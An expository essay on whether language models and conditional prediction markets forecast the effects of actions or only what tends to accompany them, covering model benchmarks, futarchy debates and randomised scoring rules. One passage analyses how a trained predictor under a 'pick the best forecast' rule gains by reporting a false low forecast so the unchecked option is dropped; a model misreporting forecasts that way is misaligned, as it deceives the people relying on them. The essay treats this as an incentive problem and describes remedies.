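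Li and Ji got similar results for two more climate experiments, with 20,785 people. They warn that other subjects and larger models may behave differently, and the three models they tested were much weaker than the ones in Vivalt's test. But even a newer model's accuracy on observed data is not evidence that it can predict the effects of actions. If a finance ministry had a model that reproduced the last 20 years of unemployment figures very accurately, that would be no evidence that the model could predict the effect of a rate cut, for the same reason that the pneumonia model's accuracy didn't make it safe for treatment decisions.

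### Saved games with one change

A trial shows what happened to a group that got the treatment and to a similar group that didn't. A computer game can also show what would have happened in the same situation under a different action. Lee and colleagues, whose placebo test was described earlier, use Freeciv, a strategy game in which civilisations build cities, discover technologies and fight wars. They stop each game at turn 60 and give the model a written report on it. The model then forecasts, for example, whether a civilisation called the Komi will have more than 25 cities at turn 240.

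To test a forecast about an action, the researchers copy the saved game, change one thing, such as turning a civilisation into a republic or adding 500 gold to its treasury, and let the copy play on. Nothing earlier in the game caused the change, which corresponds to removing the arrows into X in a causal graph, so the outcome shows what happens under do(X).

Nine models each made two forecasts for each change, one without knowing about it and one after being told. Both were scored against what happened in the changed game. Every model was more accurate when told about the change. Squared error fell by 0.029 to 0.057 for the switch to a republic and by 0.013 to 0.062 for the gold. These gains are modest compared with the same models' squared errors on the benchmark's ordinary questions, which ranged from 0.220 to 0.313. Always answering 50% gives 0.25.

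The gains show that the models could use the information, but not that they knew the size of the effect. To test that, the researchers would have to score the difference between a model's forecasts for the changed and unchanged games. Chance also affects the scores, because each forecast is scored against a single yes-or-no outcome. Lee and colleagues suggest replaying the same position many times and scoring forecasts against how often the event happens. Such a benchmark could directly measure effects in a single case, which no trial can do.

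The placebo result is hard to reconcile with these gains. When Claude Opus 4.5, which isn't one of the nine models, was told about the switch to a republic, its squared error was 0.360, more than double its error without that information. So a true fact about the game seems to have made its forecasts much worse, while the same kind of fact improved the forecasts of all nine models.

Lee and colleagues don't make clear which outcomes they used to score this test. If they used outcomes from the original game, a model that correctly changed its forecasts would score worse, and the score of 0.360 might not reflect a mistake. If they used outcomes from the changed game, Opus 4.5 badly misjudged the effects of becoming a republic. The result came from an archived trial run with one model, so it is weak evidence under either interpretation.

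The game could also show whether models can tell the two readings apart. Lee and colleagues plan to collect many games and count how often events occur together, which would give P(Y | X) to compare with P(Y | do(X)). The two should often differ. In Freeciv, a civilisation normally has to discover a technology called The Republic before it can become a republic, so those that become republics on their own are probably ahead in science and may do well anyway. A model that understood the difference would predict better results for a civilisation that became a republic on its own than for one that the researchers had switched. The observational part of the benchmark hasn't been released, so nobody can run this test yet.

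Freeciv is also very different from a real economy, since its rules are fixed and simple programs control the opponents. Ten people who tried 24 of the questions did no better as a group than someone who gave every possible answer equal probability, so their scores are of little use for judging the models.

### Changes larger than any in the past

People often consider actions that go further than any they have tried. *WHATIF-BENCH* (Ashok, Parmar and colleagues, 2026) tests how well models forecast the effects of such actions, using simulators of data centres, power grids, road traffic and water networks. The researchers imposed known relationships between a quantity, such as one computer's processor use, and the things that drive it, so they could calculate the true result of any change. In each of the 37,665 tasks, a model receives a series of past changes and their results, then forecasts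 the result of one more. The new change either repeats a past one or goes beyond the range of the earlier ones.

Each model's score is the percentage by which it reduced the error of a naive forecast that the last value will continue forever. A score of 100% would mean no error, and a negative score means the model did worse than the naive forecast.

| Model | Repeats a past change | Goes beyond past changes |
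|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 85% | 50% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84% | 43% |
| TS-ICL, a model built for forecasting series of numbers | 80% | 24% |
| XGBoost, a standard machine-learning method | 65% | 7% |
| Linear regression | 49% | −7% |

The language models did best in both columns. Their scores fell sharply when a change was unlike any in the past, and fell further when several things changed at once. With one driver, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored about 75% on the unfamiliar changes, but with five they scored 19% and 15%. A longer history helped, with Claude's score rising from 24% when it had seen one past change to 58% with the longest histories, which contained up to 64.

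These tasks contain no confounding, because the researchers set every past change themselves. The observational and interventional answers are therefore the same, but the models still struggled. Ashok and colleagues mention adding confounded or misleading drivers in future.

A central bank that has only moved its rate by a quarter or half a point should expect a less reliable forecast for a three-point cut, even if the question is worded perfectly. The same goes for a government considering a package of five measures it has never tried. The result may not fully carry over, because the models here learned only from a table of numbers, while a model asked about a large rate cut can also draw on text it was trained on about other countries.

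### Rule changes on a fact-checking platform

None of these tests involves an organisation that chose an action for its own reasons. *No Note Is an Island* (Fan, Han and colleagues, 2026) comes closest. It covers five changes that Weibo, a Chinese social network, made between November 2023 and October 2025 to the system that lets users attach fact-checking notes to posts. In May 2025, for example, Weibo began paying 5 to 50 yuan for eligible approved notes.

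The models read the new policy and up to 90 days of earlier activity, then predicted whether four measures, such as the number of notes submitted, would increase, decrease or stay about the same. The 40 questions covered the first two weeks and days 29 to 90. GPT-6 Astra got 66.7% right, Gemini 3.1 Pro 53.3%, DeepSeek-V4.1 51.7% and Qwen3.6 39.2%. Twelve people who knew the system averaged 50.0%. Always answering "increase" would have scored 40%.

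Nobody knows the true effects of these changes, so Astra's higher score doesn't show that it predicts them better. Fan and colleagues estimated what would have happened without each change by fitting a statistical model to the earlier data, and counted a gap of more than 20% from that estimate as an increase or a decrease. Anything else that affected Weibo at the time therefore counts as part of the effect. For example, if the company had brought in payments just before a busy season, the season's extra notes would count as a result of the payments. A model that predicted only what usually follows such announcements could score as well as one that predicted what the announcements cause. Fan and colleagues say that they can't use these five events to separate the effects of the policies from those of other changes at the same time.

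All five changes also came before 30 April 2026, Astra's knowledge cutoff according to the dates Vivalt collected, so Astra may have read about what followed. The 40 questions are also not fully independent, because they cover only five events, with eight questions on each. For example, after the company expanded eligibility in November 2023, seven of the eight answers were "increase".

Predicting the direction of an effect was also much easier than predicting daily activity after a change. Fan and colleagues had the models help set up a simulation of daily activity after each change, and its forecasts had average correlations of between −0.10 and 0.16 with actual daily activity. The forecasts would have been little help in planning how many reviewers to employ.

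### From trials to one-off decisions

A question about a trial indicates how the action was chosen. It describes the visitor to the shop as "randomised", or compares a treatment group with a control group, which implies that nobody's judgement decided who got what. The observational and interventional readings then agree, as they did when the central bank tossed a coin, so it doesn't matter which one the model uses. Gui and Toubia's grocery experiment showed that stating the random assignment can itself make a model's answers more accurate.

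Suppose two models both know everything about the invented country. When told that the bank draws lots, both put the chance that unemployment rises at 25% with a cut and 38% without one. When asked simply "What happens to unemployment if the bank cuts rates?", one model still answers 25% and 38%, but the other answers 50% and 23%. Both would get full marks on a test made up of trials, but the second would do better on a test made up of ordinary events, because unemployment rises after 50% of the bank's own cuts. Vivalt notes that AI now does better than people at forecasting geopolitical events, but a good record of that kind doesn't show which of the two models you have.

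The misreading would also produce a much larger error than ordinary forecasting does. Astra's median error in Vivalt's test was less than 3 percentage points on a yes-or-no outcome. In the invented country, someone who treats the observational figures as the effect of a cut is wrong by 40 points. So it would be a mistake to apply Vivalt's error rates to an answer about a rate cut unless it is clear whether the answer is observational or interventional. This is a concern because in Zhang and Coston's coding tasks, even new models usually estimated the wrong quantity in two of three cases unless the prompt helped them.

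Only two papers in Vivalt's sample study actions that people chose in the ordinary way, without random assignment. One is about school phone bans, and the other is about limits on buying sugary drinks with American food benefits. Both estimate the policy's effect by comparing how outcomes changed with and without it. They supplied at most 53 of the 1,459 questions, too few to show whether the models do worse without random assignment.

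The trial results are most useful for decisions that could be tested in a trial. A labour ministry that wonders whether to send unemployed people a weekly letter of encouragement can describe to a language model the trial it would run, including who would and wouldn't get the letter, what it would measure and when. It should do this in detail, since fuller plans tended to get better forecasts, and ask for a range as well as a best guess. The forecast will be for a trial of limited size, and sending the letter to everyone would achieve less if it helped some people find jobs that others would otherwise have got.

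The central bank is in a weaker position. Nobody has run trials of rate cuts, so wording the question as a trial makes clear which reading is meant but doesn't give the model any trial results to use. The model has to rely on what economists have written and on a historical record in which rate cuts and bad economies go together. The officials also know things the model doesn't, which would make no difference in a trial but matters a great deal when they choose whether to cut rates. None of these tests measured how accurate models are in that situation.

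Researchers could start testing language models in medicine, where patient records and clinical trials sometimes disagree about the same treatment, as they probably would about the blood-pressure drugs that seemed to raise a New Zealand smoker's risk. They could describe the patients to a model, ask simply what happens if they take the drug, and see whether its answer is closer to the trial or to the records. They would have to use trials that hadn't yet reported, because the model might otherwise remember the result. Central banks and company boards have no trial to compare with unless they settle some of their own decisions by lottery, which could mean passing over the option they think is best.

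## Why conditional prediction markets price the observational reading

A central bank with no trials to learn from could open one betting market on whether unemployment will rise if it cuts rates in June and another on whether it will rise if it leaves them alone, then compare the prices. Betting markets have a good record with ordinary forecasts. Berg and Rietz (2003), in *Prediction Markets as Decision Support Systems*, report that the Iowa Electronic Markets, which have taken bets on American elections since 1988, predicted results better than polls did. But a conditional market rewards traders for knowing what tends to accompany a cut, so a trader who bets only on the cut's effect loses money to the others.

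### How the price settles

A contract in the "cut" market pays $1 if the bank cuts and unemployment then rises, and nothing if the bank cuts and unemployment doesn't rise. If the bank doesn't cut, the market cancels every trade and returns everyone's money. For someone who buys a contract at price p,

expected profit = P(X) × [P(Y | X) − p] + P(not X) × 0

Traders expect to gain by buying when the price p is below P(Y | X) and by selling when p is above it, so their trades push p toward that value. Trade stops when p equals P(Y | X), the observational answer. P(X) affects how much traders can earn by correcting a wrong price, but not the right price itself.

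Suppose a trader in the invented country buys one contract at 40 cents before each of the 1,000 meetings. She gets her money back after the 660 meetings without a cut. She spends $136 on the other 340 contracts and collects $169, because unemployment rises after 169 of the cuts. Her $33 profit will attract other buyers, who push the price up to 50 cents. The price in the "no cut" market settles at 23 cents for the same reason, so both prices match the misleading figures from the raw record.

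An economist who knows that a cut would lower the risk from 38% to 25% loses money in the "cut" market. If she sells contracts there at 30 cents because she thinks they are worth 25, she takes in $102 over the 340 cuts and pays out $169, a loss of $67.

Hanson gets the same price without refunds in *Conditional Markets*, a set of slides from 2002, by combining ordinary contracts. In the invented country, a contract that pays $1 if the bank cuts would cost 34 cents, and one that pays $1 if the bank cuts and unemployment rises would cost 16.9 cents. Dividing the second price by the first gives 50%. *Prediction Markets are Confounded*, Anders_H's 2015 post with the example of an election and a North Korean attack, uses contracts of this kind. Clinton has a 3/7 chance of winning, and the chance that she wins and North Korea attacks is 1/7. Dividing 1/7 by 3/7 gives the misleading 1/3.

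### The Republican nomination of 1996

In early 1996 the Iowa markets offered contracts of this type. If the Republicans nominated Bob Dole, one contract paid $1 times their share of the two-party vote and another paid $1 times the Democratic share. Both paid nothing if the Republicans nominated someone else. There were similar pairs for Steve Forbes, Phil Gramm and later Lamar Alexander. The two shares add up to 1, so a pair's combined price was the market's estimate of that candidate's chance of being nominated. If the Dole contracts had cost 30 and 36 cents, for example, traders would have given him a 66% chance of the nomination and expected him to win 30/66, or 45%, of the two-party vote if nominated.

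Berg and Rietz conclude that Republicans could have seen from these prices that Dole was a weak candidate and picked someone stronger. That conclusion uses an observational price to answer an interventional question. If strong candidates tend to stay out of a race against a popular president, Dole's nomination was partly a sign that Clinton was popular, and the price doesn't show how much better anyone else would have done against him.

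They also argue that Colin Powell would have been a strong candidate. Over about four and a half months, each percentage-point rise in Powell's chance of entering the contest at the convention went with a fall of about 0.04 points in Clinton's estimated chance of winning. But if Powell was more inclined to run when Clinton looked weak, the two prices would have moved in opposite directions even if a Powell candidacy made no difference. Clinton's price jumped on 8 November 1995, when Powell announced that he wouldn't run. This is better evidence, since little else is likely to have changed in a day. Even then, traders may have wondered whether Powell had seen private polls.

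### Scoring a predictor only when X happens

A developer who trains a language model on conditional questions can create the same incentive without a market. Suppose the developer asks the model many times, "If the bank cuts rates in June, will unemployment rise?" When the bank doesn't cut, nobody knows the right answer, so the developer drops the question. When the bank does cut, the developer penalizes the model by its squared error.

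In the invented country, only the questions where the bank chose to cut count towards the score. On those questions, a model that always predicts 50% has an average penalty of 0.25, while one that predicts 25%, the true risk if someone imposes a cut, has an average penalty of 0.31. Training therefore moves the model towards 50%. Any other strictly proper penalty would do the same. Under such a penalty, a forecaster expects the best score only by reporting what it believes, and here it is scored on its belief about the occasions when the bank chose to cut. A model trained to match the prices in conditional markets would also learn to predict 50%.

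The problem gets worse if the predictor's answers influence the decision. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) describes the MAX rule, under which an organisation always takes the action with the highest forecast chance of success. Suppose project A would succeed 60% of the time and project B 10% of the time. If the predictor reports these figures, the organisation will choose A and the predictor's average squared error will be 0.24. If it reports 5% for A and 10% for B, the organisation will choose B and the error will be only 0.09. Nobody will check the false forecast for A, because A won't go ahead. The predictor has an incentive to misreport even if it doesn't care which project is chosen, because B's likely failure is easier to forecast than A's uncertain outcome.

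*Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) traces the difficulty to forecasts that can't be checked. If the organisation doesn't take an action, nobody observes its consequences, so no strictly proper rule can score a forecast of them.

### Letting the price decide

As a remedy for markets, Anders_H proposed that the government commit absolutely to choosing whichever option the market favours on a date announced in advance, and reverse all trades on the other option.

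For the central bank, this would remove the confounding, because officials would no longer use their own judgement and a cut would not reveal what they know about the economy. Traders who know only that the economy is bad 30% of the time would price the risk at 25 cents with a cut and 38 cents without one, and the bank would correctly cut. Anders_H also listed drawbacks. The government could pursue only one measure of success, since any other consideration might conflict with the price, and reversing trades is awkward if some traders have already withdrawn their winnings.

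Dynomight replied in a June 2025 post that letting the price decide doesn't make it measure the effect, because the decision then depends on what other traders know. The argument uses a bent coin that you believe has a 40% chance of landing heads, so a contract that pays $1 for heads is worth 40 cents to you. Now suppose that after you buy the contract, someone will scan the coin to find its true bias, then flip it if the chance of heads is at least 50% and refund you otherwise. The contract is now worth at least 50 cents, because you get your money back if the coin is worse than that. For example, if you think the true chance of heads is equally likely to be 20% or 60%, the average is 40% but the contract is worth 60 cents.

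Dynomight then replaces the scanner with a market. The organiser flips the coin only if the contract's price closes above 50 cents. Other traders may know more than you do, so a high closing price is evidence that the coin is good, just as the scan was. Your best bid is therefore above 40 cents, though perhaps not by much.

Some of Dynomight's readers objected that this reasoning fails for anyone whose own bid decides the matter. If you accidentally push the price from 40 to 51 cents just before the market closes, you should sell rather than conclude that someone must have discovered a good coin. Dynomight accepts that a trader who knows she is the last to bid has a reason to bid what she believes, but doubts that a market can work well if everyone waits for the final second.

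The bent coin shows that the price can be too high, and Dynomight's example with two coins shows that the worse option can have the higher price. Coin A has a 60% chance of heads. Coin B is rigged to give the same result on every flip, with a 59% chance that this result is heads, so coin A is the better choice. The organiser will flip whichever coin has the higher price and refund bets on the other. But a contract on B is attractive if somebody may find out which kind of coin it is. If they find that it always lands heads, its price will rise, the organiser will flip it and you will win. If they find that it always lands tails, its price will collapse and you will get your money back.

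### Why no payout rule fixes the price

Dynomight proves that if a market refunds all bets when the final price is too low, no payout rule can make traders reveal what they believe about every flip.

Let x be what you paid, y the final market price and z the outcome, and let the payout be any function f(x, y, z). The only restriction is that you get x back whenever y is below some threshold c. Your expected payout is then

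P(y < c) × x + P(y ≥ c) × E[f(x, y, z) | y ≥ c]

where E means the average you expect. Your beliefs about how the coin would land when the price is below c don't appear anywhere in this formula. The table shows two people who would pay the same amount for any such contract, assuming that they also agree about which final prices are likely.

| | Chance that the flip goes ahead | Heads if it goes ahead | Heads if someone flipped it anyway after a low price | Overall chance of heads |
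|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 50% | 60% | 20% | 40% |
| Ben | 50% | 60% | 44% | 52% |

No payout can make Ana bid 40 cents and Ben 52, because they disagree only about cases in which no money changes hands.

Dynomight's original proof assumed only that the two people expect the same average outcome when the bet goes ahead. A reader pointed out that this wasn't enough, because the payout could depend on more than the average. Suppose the contract is about a share price. Ana is sure that it will be $100, and Ben thinks $50 and $150 are equally likely. Both expect $100 on average, but a contract that pays only above $120 is worth something only to Ben. Dynomight now assumes that the two people agree on the full joint probabilities of the final price and the outcome whenever the bet goes ahead, which makes the proof work.

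The theorem shows only that the price of one contract can't reveal a trader's overall belief about one action. An organisation mostly wants to know which of two actions is better, and the market on the other action carries information too. The two-coin example shows that the ranking can also be wrong, which the theorem does not. The theorem also assumes that the market refunds every bet after a low price, so it doesn't apply if a lottery sometimes makes the action go ahead anyway.

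### The Manifold trial

In 2025 Bolton Bailey ran the two-coin market on Manifold, a play-money betting site. Under the rules, the organiser would reveal what kind of coin B was 24 hours before the close. According to the site's newsletter, *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate*, traders quickly pushed coin B to about 90%, although everyone knew it was the worse bet for an immediate flip. Another user tried to correct the prices by creating further markets based on the coins, but the gap remained.

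Traders had good reason to go that high. If the market always flips the right coin after the announcement, B gets flipped only when it always lands heads, and a contract on it is worth nearly $1. In his reply on Overcoming Bias, Hanson allows for a chance α that the market flips the wrong coin anyway. The fair price for B is then

0.59 × (1 − α) / [0.59 × (1 − α) + 0.41 × α]

A price of 90 cents fits an α of about 14%, which seems a reasonable allowance for mistakes on a play-money site, so the traders were pricing the contract sensibly. They were estimating how often B lands heads when it gets flipped, whereas someone choosing a coin before the announcement needed to know how often B would land heads if they flipped it.

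By the time the market closed, everyone knew what coin B was and the prices were right, as Dynomight acknowledges. The trial therefore confirms that prices can mislead while a market is open, but not that the market would choose the wrong coin.

The newsletter compares the set-up to gerrymandering, where someone arranges things to get an unfair result. It lists three artificial features: traders know the exact odds, the truth about one option comes out before the market closes, and the market decides by itself. Only the exact odds seem artificial, and they simplify the arithmetic, since the same thing would happen if traders had to guess them. News about a policy, such as the results of an audit or a pilot project, often arrives while people are still debating it. And Anders_H recommended letting the market decide by itself.

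Manifold's users then ran another test of futarchy, in which the site played rock-paper-scissors against a user called Tumbles. Tumbles secretly fixed his move before each round, and Manifold played whichever move had the highest price. Manifold won four rounds to three. The newsletter doesn't present this as a serious test, and a player who chose at random would win such a match half the time.

### Price, then information, then decision

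Hanson accepts that both kinds of price are biased and agrees that basing decisions on them would be a mistake. He attributes the bias to information that arrives after traders set the price but before anyone decides, and he thinks organisations can avoid this.

Dynomight had meanwhile devised a version of the two-coin market that keeps going wrong until it closes. Every day the organiser draws a random whole number from 1 to 30. If it is 1, the market ends and the organiser flips the coin with the higher price. If it is 2, the organiser reveals what kind of coin B is. Any other number changes nothing. The first two outcomes are equally likely each day, so there is an even chance that the organiser reveals B's type before the market ends.

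To find B's price, suppose traders expect B to have the higher price if the market ends before the announcement. B then gets flipped in two situations. Half the time there is no announcement, and B gets flipped whatever it is. The other half of the time there is an announcement, and B gets flipped only if it always lands heads. The probability of a flip is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.59 = 0.795. Whenever B is the kind that lands heads it gets flipped, so the probability of a flip that lands heads is 0.59. The fair price is therefore

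0.59 / 0.795 ≈ 0.74

B trades at 74 cents and A at 60, so B has the higher price, as traders expected. If the market ends before the announcement, the organiser flips B, which has a 59% chance of heads, instead of A, which has a 60% chance. In the terms used for the central bank, P(heads | B gets flipped) is 74% and P(heads | do(flip B)) is 59%.

One percentage point is a small loss, but a worse coin would also win. If the chance that B always lands heads were only 44%, its fair price would be 0.44 / 0.72, or 61 cents, still above A's. The organiser would then lose 16 points whenever the market ended early. For the original coin B, an announcement chance above 4% raises its price above A's, but when the chance is that small, B can only win if it is almost as good as A.

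Hanson's remedy for an uncertain deadline is to treat each day as a separate decision and run a market just before each one, with three options: flip A, flip B, or wait. No news can come out between the pricing and that day's decision, so A is worth 60 cents and B 59. A contract on waiting would pay $1 if the coin that eventually gets flipped lands heads. Half the time, waiting leads to an announcement, and the organiser then flips B if it always lands heads and A otherwise, which gives heads with probability 0.59 + 0.41 × 0.60 = 83.6%. The other half of the time, the deadline arrives first and the organiser flips A. The contract on waiting is therefore worth 72 cents on average. So the market would correctly price waiting highest, and would correctly price A highest when time ran out.

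This also explains what was wrong with the 74-cent price. Part of it was the value of finding out more before committing, which the old market included in the price of coin B. With a "wait" contract, traders can price that value separately.

### Hanson's chief executive

Hanson gave talks about decision selection bias long before the coins. His diagram plots a company's future share price if it dismisses its chief executive against the price if it keeps him. Traders know only that the truth lies somewhere inside an oval, while the board knows the exact point and picks the better option. Traders therefore estimate the share price after a dismissal by averaging over only the part of the oval where dismissal is better, and the price after keeping him by averaging over only the part where keeping him is better. In Hanson's drawing, the share price at the centre of the whole oval is higher if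 the company dismisses him, but the traders' estimate is higher for keeping him.

An invented example gives the same result. Dismissing a company's chief executive would bring its shares to $100. Keeping him would bring them to $120 if his new product works and $70 if it doesn't, with equal odds. The directors already know whether it works.

| | Average over both cases | Market's conditional price |
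|---|---|---|
| Dismiss | $100 | $100 |
| Keep | $95 | $120 |

Anyone with only the traders' knowledge should favour dismissal. But the board keeps him only when the product works, so the market price for keeping him is $120. The directors know about the product, so they don't need the prices to decide. The prices mislead outsiders, such as a large shareholder who sees $120 against $100 as a reason to back him. If the board instead promised to follow the prices and ignored what it knew, the prices would correctly favour dismissal, at $100 against $95 for keeping him.

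On Overcoming Bias, Hanson says he designed the drawing as a worst case, and that the problem was rare when he varied the shape of the oval. That is some reassurance for decisions that nobody has arranged to exploit the problem, but less when people can choose what to propose. Someone who wants a project approved could pick one with very uncertain results and promise an important announcement about it before the deadline. Traders would then pay more for the project, for the same reason they paid more for coin B.

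### Trading insiders and announced deadlines

Hanson's other remedies deal with information that the decision-makers have and traders lack. He would let the decision-makers and their advisers trade, or publish what they know. If one of the bank's officials knows that the economy is bad, she can profit by buying contracts until the price is 60 cents in the "cut" market and 80 cents in the other, which are the figures the bank needs. He would also announce the decision date clearly, take the average price over a short period just before it, and pay traders extra for information in the period leading up to the decision so they don't hold it back.

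Both remedies are necessary. If the officials trade in January and the vote is in June, their January trades can't reflect what they learn in May. If the market is open the day before the vote but nobody inside the bank trades, the prices are still 50 and 23 cents. Letting officials bet on the results of their own votes is also risky, because an official who holds many contracts in one market has a reason to vote for the option that makes those contracts pay. Some insiders would be breaking the law by trading at all.

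*Mantic Monday*, a January 2026 blog post by Scott Alexander, proposes getting an early answer from a second pair of markets, in which people bet on what the prices in the first pair will be on the day before the decision.

Its example is an American election with a 25% chance that someone strikes oil beforehand. Under the Democrats the economy would grow by 10% with oil and 5% without it, and under the Republicans by 7% and 2%, so the Democrats are better by 3 points either way. But voters reward the Republicans for the oil, electing them 90% of the time if there is oil and 50% of the time if there isn't. Ordinary conditional markets would show growth of about 5.3% for the Democrats and 3.9% for the Republicans, a gap of less than half the real difference. By the day before the election, everyone will know whether there is oil. The expected price on that day is 0.25 × 10 + 0.75 × 5 = 6.25%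 for the Democrats and 0.25 × 7 + 0.75 × 2 = 3.25% for the Republicans, and the gap between them is the real difference of 3 points.

Here traders do the finance minister's adjustment calculation. For the June rate cut, traders in January would expect later prices of 25 cents with a cut and 38 cents without one. One question in the post is whether the method still works if a policy helps more in some conditions than in others. It does. In the invented country, a cut lowers the risk by 20 points in a bad economy and 10 in a good one, and the method still gives the right answer.

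Anders_H considered and rejected a separate conditional market for each state of the world, because the number of markets would grow exponentially with the number of confounders and people would disagree about which ones to include. Betting on a later price avoids both problems because nobody has to list the confounders. Traders in the second pair of markets also never need refunds, because both prices exist on the day before the decision. The method can't capture anything that influences the decision but that traders don't know by then, such as the officials' private view of the economy.

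### What remains in dispute

Hanson and Dynomight agree on more than the titles of their posts suggest. Both accept that a conditional price will differ from the effect of acting if traders expect the decision to use information they don't yet have, and that random decisions would solve the problem. Dynomight still thinks people should run more conditional markets, as long as they treat the prices like any other observational statistics.

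Hanson and Dynomight disagree about how much an organisation has to do before it can trust the price. Hanson thinks good timing and informed traders are practical and usually enough. Dynomight thinks anyone who claims that a market reveals effects should state the assumptions and show that they hold, and that every known fix has a drawback. Dynomight's position is stronger for existing markets, since most of them close long before the decision and the decision-makers have promised nothing. Hanson's is stronger for a market that an organisation designs for the purpose, with the decision made as soon as the market closes.

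Even then, a price can be wrong because nobody is paid enough to correct it. A trader's expected profit is multiplied by P(X), so it shrinks when the action is unlikely. Suppose traders know that the economy is bad, so the bank has only a 10% chance of leaving rates alone, and the price in the "no cut" market is 60 cents when it should be 80. A buyer expects to make 0.1 × 20 = 2 cents on each contract. If the contract ties up her 60 cents for a year, she could earn more from a savings account that pays 4%, which would give her 2.4 cents. The Manifold newsletter raises the same objection. At 60 cents, the market shows no benefit from a cut that lowers the risk by 20 points.

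When prices determine the decision, traders can also exploit the refunds. *Public Projects with Preferences and Predictions* (2024) notes that cancelling trades on unchosen options can reward people for misreporting their beliefs. *Carroll Mechanisms* (2026) cites a proof by Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm that, in some decision markets, a fully informed trader who doesn't care about the decision can gain by causing a worse one. Suppose option A has a 60% chance of success and a price of 60 cents, while option B has a 30% chance and a price of 10 cents. Moments before the close, a trader buys B until its price reaches 30 cents and sells A until its price falls to 29. B is chosen, so the market cancels her sales of A, which would have lost her money. She keeps her contracts on B, which she bought for less than they are worth.

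People who care about the decision have an additional motive to distort a forecast. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011) gives the example of a hiring committee member who misstates the odds that a candidate will take another job, so that the committee makes its offer to someone the member prefers. Hanson is more optimistic about markets in his slides. He argues that traders can allow for manipulation if they know roughly how much others want to push the price, and that the money manipulators are willing to lose attracts better-informed traders. This defence is weaker against a last-minute push, and weaker still if the push will succeed, because traders who buy the option that isn't chosen only get their money back.

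Another critic of futarchy argues that traders can create a confounder among themselves, even if the price alone determines the decision. The example is a proposal to spend half a billion dollars on a giant bronze bull in Times Square, which would slightly harm the country's welfare. If traders believe that a market would approve such a luxury only when the economy is strong, they will treat approval as good news about the economy and pay more for a contract on welfare given approval. This self-fulfilling belief could get the bull approved.

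The argument is sound for trades made while the decision is still uncertain. It is harder to defend at an announced closing time, when traders can see both prices and approval would reveal nothing new. Someone who realised that rejecting the bull was better could then buy the "reject" contract until its price passed the other contract's, and would expect to profit. She would need enough money to do this on her own, because a trader who buys too little to change the decision gets a refund. Whether real markets have enough traders like that is an empirical question, and Hanson has said he hopes to run laboratory experiments to look for reliable ways of turning prices into decisions.

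## Randomising some decisions so that forecasts of effects can be scored

Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of rising unemployment at 38% if the central bank leaves interest rates alone in June. If the bank cuts rates, nobody can check this figure. If it leaves them alone, the forecast can be scored, but a forecaster who expects this does better by answering 23%, the observational figure. Both problems disappear if the officials sometimes draw lots and the question mentions it: "If the officials draw lots in June and the result is no cut, will unemployment rise?" The answer can be scored whenever the draw results in no cut, and the best answer is 38%, because the result of a lottery carries no information about the economy. Asking a language model to imagine a lottery does not produce outcomes to score.

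The officials need to randomise only occasionally. Suppose they toss a fair coin at 5% of their meetings and use their own judgement at the rest. In 1,000 meetings, the coin produces about 25 cuts and 25 decisions not to cut. The price should settle at 25 cents in a market that refunds all trades unless a coin toss led to a cut, and at 38 cents in the equivalent market for tosses that led to no cut.

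The market has to refund every bet unless the coin made the decision. If it also counts the officials' decisions, it mixes the 25 cuts from the coin with about 323 that the officials chose, and the prices are still 48 cents for "cut" and 23 cents for "no cut". The critic of futarchy who came up with the giant bronze bull worked out the general rule: settling a share ε of decisions by coin toss only multiplies the strength of the link between the decision and the economy by 1 − ε. Here, the bank becomes 76 percentage points more likely to cut in a bad economy than in a good one, instead of 80.

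### Ways of adding a lottery

In a 2006 article, which he quotes on Overcoming Bias, Hanson imagined an organisation that rolls two dice and, if both show a one, tosses a coin to decide whether to change a policy. Traders bet on what follows each result of the toss. The organisation makes its own decision 35 times out of 36. Dynomight describes the same idea with a 20-sided die. If it shows 1 to 19, everyone gets a refund and the decision-maker does what she likes, including following the prices if she wants. If it shows 20, the bets count and a coin toss determines the decision.

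Dynomight also suggests using it in research funding. A funder collects proposals for 100 expensive trials, such as a test of whether a universal basic income helps people flourish, and opens a market on the result of each. It funds five at random and pays the traders who predicted their results. It refunds the trades on the other 95 and uses their market prices to choose ten more trials to fund.

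Hanson thinks dropping a planned change does much less harm than making one you had decided against, so he proposes that a futarchy system reject at random about 5% of the changes it would otherwise accept. He expects this to give good estimates of what happens without a change. A reader replied that the market would surely have to be conditional on the random rejection. The bank example supports this. If the officials block 17 of their 340 planned cuts at random, unemployment rises after about 11 or 12 of them, or 68%. A market on all decisions not to cut would mix these 17 with the 660 ordinary ones, and its price would be 24 cents, compared with 68 cents for a market on the blocked cuts alone.

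The 68 cents in this corrected version and the 50 cents in the ordinary "cut" market both describe meetings at which the officials wanted to cut, so the 18-point gap between them is the true effect of cutting at those meetings. The effect of cutting at every meeting is smaller, at 13 points, because the officials mostly want to cut in bad economies, where cuts help more. A government could use the 18 points to check whether the bank's cuts work, but it would learn nothing about the 660 meetings at which the bank didn't want to cut.

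Other supporters of decision markets would go further, cancelling 99.9% of the markets and deciding at random in the remaining 0.1%. The organisation then almost never has to act against its judgement. But traders have little reason to research a bet that counts only once in 1,000 times, so the organiser has to raise the stakes to match.

### Paying more for unlikely actions

*Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, by Chen, Kash and colleagues, works out how much to raise the stakes. It begins with a manager who must hire one of two developers. The market gives developer A a 60% chance of finishing on time and developer B an 80% chance. An expert agrees about B but thinks A's chance is 70%. If she only corrects A's figure, the manager still hires B and she earns nothing. If she also pushes B's figure below 70%, the manager hires A and she is paid for improving A's forecast.

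Their solution has two parts. The manager chooses by lottery, giving each action a chance above zero, and divides each forecaster's score by the chance of the action that comes up. If action a has probability d(a) and the forecaster expects a score of s(a) for her forecast about it, her expected payment is

sum over a of d(a) × s(a) / d(a) = sum over a of s(a)

The probabilities cancel, so she expects the same payment as if the manager took every action and scored every forecast. She therefore can't gain by steering the decision, and with a strictly proper score, she does best by reporting what she believes about each action.

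In the earlier example of two projects, a predictor gained by giving project A a 5% chance of success instead of 60%. That example shows that both parts are necessary. Suppose the organisation now takes the project with the better forecast 95% of the time and the other one 5% of the time.

| Report | Expected penalty, lottery only | Expected penalty, lottery and division |
|---|---|---|
| Honest: 60% for A, 10% for B | 0.23 | 0.33 |
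| False: 5% for A, 10% for B | 0.11 | 0.63 |

With the lottery alone, the forecaster still does better by reporting falsely, because the organisation seldom checks the false report. After division, the penalty from the rare check on project A is large enough to make honesty the better choice.

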